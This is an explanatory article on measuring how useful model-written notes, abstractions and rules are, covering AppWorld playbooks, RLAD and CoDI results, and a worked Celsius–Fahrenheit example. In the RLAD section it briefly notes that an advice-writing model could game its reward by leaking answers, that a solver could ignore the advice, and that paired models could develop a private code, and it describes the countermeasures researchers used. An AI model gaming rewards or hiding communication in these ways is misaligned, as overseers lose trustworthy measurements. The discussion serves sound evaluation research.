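One alternative was to give the model as many raw training examples as would fit. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, this raised the average score from 42.4% to 46.0%.

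An agent can perform worse with badly kept notes than with none. In an earlier method, a model rewrote all its notes after each task. On AppWorld, the agent's accuracy was 63.7% without notes and 66.7% when the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens. The model then condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed notes than with concise generalisations. StrategyBench reports a similar result. Strategies based on 30 examples were more repetitive than those based on three, but raised accuracy from 20.9% to 25.5%. However, the extra examples may also have made the strategies more correct, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail.

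If a playbook helps because of its details, a large gain is weak evidence that the system found a general rule. A playbook can contain code for a particular app or a warning about one common error, and a hundred such entries may be very useful even if none of them covers an unfamiliar app. To separate the benefit of details from the benefit of general rules, a tester can report the gain separately for new problems that resemble an entry and those that don't.

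Notes also lose some of their value when a different model uses them. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a successor to ACE that improves both the notes and the way an agent writes them. When a weaker model used notes that a stronger one had written, performance dropped 4% to 7% less than with earlier methods. A tester who tries the notes only on the model that wrote them will miss the remaining loss.

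### Rewarding rules that help

If developers can measure how useful a stated rule is, they can also train models to state more useful ones. In *RLAD*, Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained two small models together. The first reads a mathematics problem and writes an *abstraction*, a short piece of general advice about it. The second tries to solve the problem using that advice. The first model's reward is the share of the second model's attempts that succeed.

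Like the OLMo model that learned to list trains, a writer with this kind of reward may find an easier way to earn it, such as including the answer in its advice. Qu and colleagues told the writer not to include the answer and had another model check whether it had. They also tested the abstractions on which the writer first trained by giving a model the advice without the problem. That model never produced the right answer in 16 attempts.

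The solver could also learn to ignore the advice. To prevent this, the researchers mixed in problems without any abstraction and gave no reward for solving them, so the solver could earn reward only by solving problems that came with advice.

The table compares three versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter solver on two mathematics competitions. DAPO is a training method that uses no abstractions. The figures are percentages of correct answers. When the solver received abstractions, its results are averaged over four abstractions per problem.

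| Solver | AIME 2025, without | AIME 2025, with | AMC 2023, without | AMC 2023, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 33.8 | 36.3 | 86.4 | 78.0 |
| Trained with DAPO | 37.9 | 34.9 | 86.4 | 82.0 |
| Trained with RLAD | 38.0 | 42.5 | 87.3 | 88.4 |

Abstractions added 4.4 points to the RLAD solver's score on AIME 2025. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is little more than one problem. The solver trained with DAPO did worse with abstractions on both competitions, which suggests that a solver may need training before it can use advice.

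On AIME 2025, RLAD scored 42.5%, about 12% higher than DAPO's 37.9%. With the best of the four abstractions for each problem, it scored 48.3%, or 27% higher than DAPO. Neither result supports the 44% average improvement over DAPO reported in the paper's introduction. The best-of-four score is also a poor measure of usefulness, because choosing the best abstraction requires knowing which attempts were right.

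Two other comparisons are more favourable. OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model that hadn't trained with the writer, improved from 80.4% to 85.8% when given the abstractions. The researchers also gave RLAD and DAPO the same number of attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. With the largest number of attempts, RLAD solved 87% and DAPO 82%. This comparison still doesn't count the computation used to write the abstractions, and the two solvers were trained differently, so the abstractions may not account for the whole difference.

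RLAD's writer is given the problem before it offers advice, so its abstractions are closer to hints than to rules drawn from earlier cases. The writer's skill, rather than the abstractions, carries over to new problems. Wang and colleagues' method, CoDI, is closer to a test of induction because its writer is given only examples. A separate solver applies the writer's rule to a question the writer hasn't seen. The solver doesn't change during training, so the two models can't develop a private code.

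CoDI rewards a rule according to how far the solver's accuracy exceeds a running baseline for that task, with a bonus if the solver is confident. On unfamiliar kinds of tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 53.3% before training when it answered directly from examples and 38.3% when it used its own rules. After training, it scored 55.6% from examples and 63.0% from its rules, so writing a rule now raised its accuracy instead of lowering it.

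Rewarding rules for accuracy alone, without subtracting a baseline, gave 56.7% on unfamiliar tasks and 31.7% on familiar ones, where CoDI's full reward gave 64.7%. Having a judge model reward the rules also did worse than the full reward, at 57.3% on unfamiliar tasks and 49.0% on familiar ones.

### Why a true rule may not help, and a false one may

Suppose a solver has to convert temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit without writing anything down, and any answer within five degrees counts as right. The correct rule is to multiply by 1.8 and add 32. A common rule of thumb is to double the number and add 30. This rule is false, since it gives 70 instead of 68 for 20°C, but its answers are within five degrees of the correct ones between −15°C and 35°C. A solver who makes mistakes when multiplying by 1.8 may do better with the false rule on weather forecasts. The false rule fails on oven temperatures,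 giving 430 instead of 392 for 200°C.

A third rule is that Fahrenheit temperature increases linearly with Celsius temperature. This is true but too abstract to use without two known points on the line.

Each CoDI rule has three parts: a statement of the regularity, steps for applying it and a description of where it applies. Leaving out the steps reduced accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 63.0% to 2.7%, while leaving out the regularity reduced it only to 39.7%. The near-zero score suggests that the steps also specified how the solver should present its answer.

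A solver may also fail to follow a rule that is both true and specific. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the task is to decide whether a series of moves returns to the starting point. Before training, the model wrote a rule with the correct instruction to track the moves and check the final position, but it also retold one of the examples in the rule. The solver matched the new question to that example and copied its answer, "yes", although the moves ended elsewhere. A marker who graded only the instruction to track the moves would have marked that instruction correct.

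Advice can also help despite containing an error. One problem in RLAD concerns sets of divisors of 2025, which is 3<sup>4</sup> × 5<sup>2</sup>. The abstraction's advice is to write each divisor as a pair of exponents, the first for 3 and the second for 5. A set then has 2025 as its least common multiple if the largest first exponent is 4 and the largest second exponent is 2. The solver used this advice. But the abstraction illustrates it with the pairs (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), and its example requires the largest exponents to be 3 and 2. This is impossible, because the only pair with a 3 in first place also has a 3 in second place. A strict marker would reject the abstraction, even though its main idea is true and useful.

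### Reporting both

A rule's usefulness depends on the solver, the problems and the alternative it is compared with, even though its truth doesn't depend on who reads it. A report should therefore give the correctness grade and the gain from using the rule separately, and state which solver, problems and alternative the gain refers to. The invented results below are for the temperature rules. Gains are in percentage points over the same solver without a rule, using equal resources.

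| Stated rule | Correct? | Gain on weather | Gain on ovens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 1.8 and add 32 | Yes | +20 | +35 |
| Double it and add 30 | No | +30 | −10 |
| Fahrenheit rises in a straight line with Celsius | Yes, but incomplete | 0 | 0 |

A single combined score would hide the most important result, which is that the second rule is the best one for weather but harmful for ovens. The report should also say how many answers each rule fixed and how many it spoiled. A rule that fixes 32 answers and spoils 12 has the same net gain as one that fixes 20 and spoils none, but it is riskier to rely on.

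When a correct rule brings no gain, the tester can check whether the designer's wording of the target rule helps more. If it does, the system found the rule but expressed it badly for this solver. If it doesn't, the solver may be unable to apply the rule, or may not have needed it. When an incorrect rule brings a gain, the tester should first check whether it contains answers and whether an irrelevant rule would help as much. If neither explains the gain, the rule is probably a good approximation, and the tester should then look for problems on which it fails.
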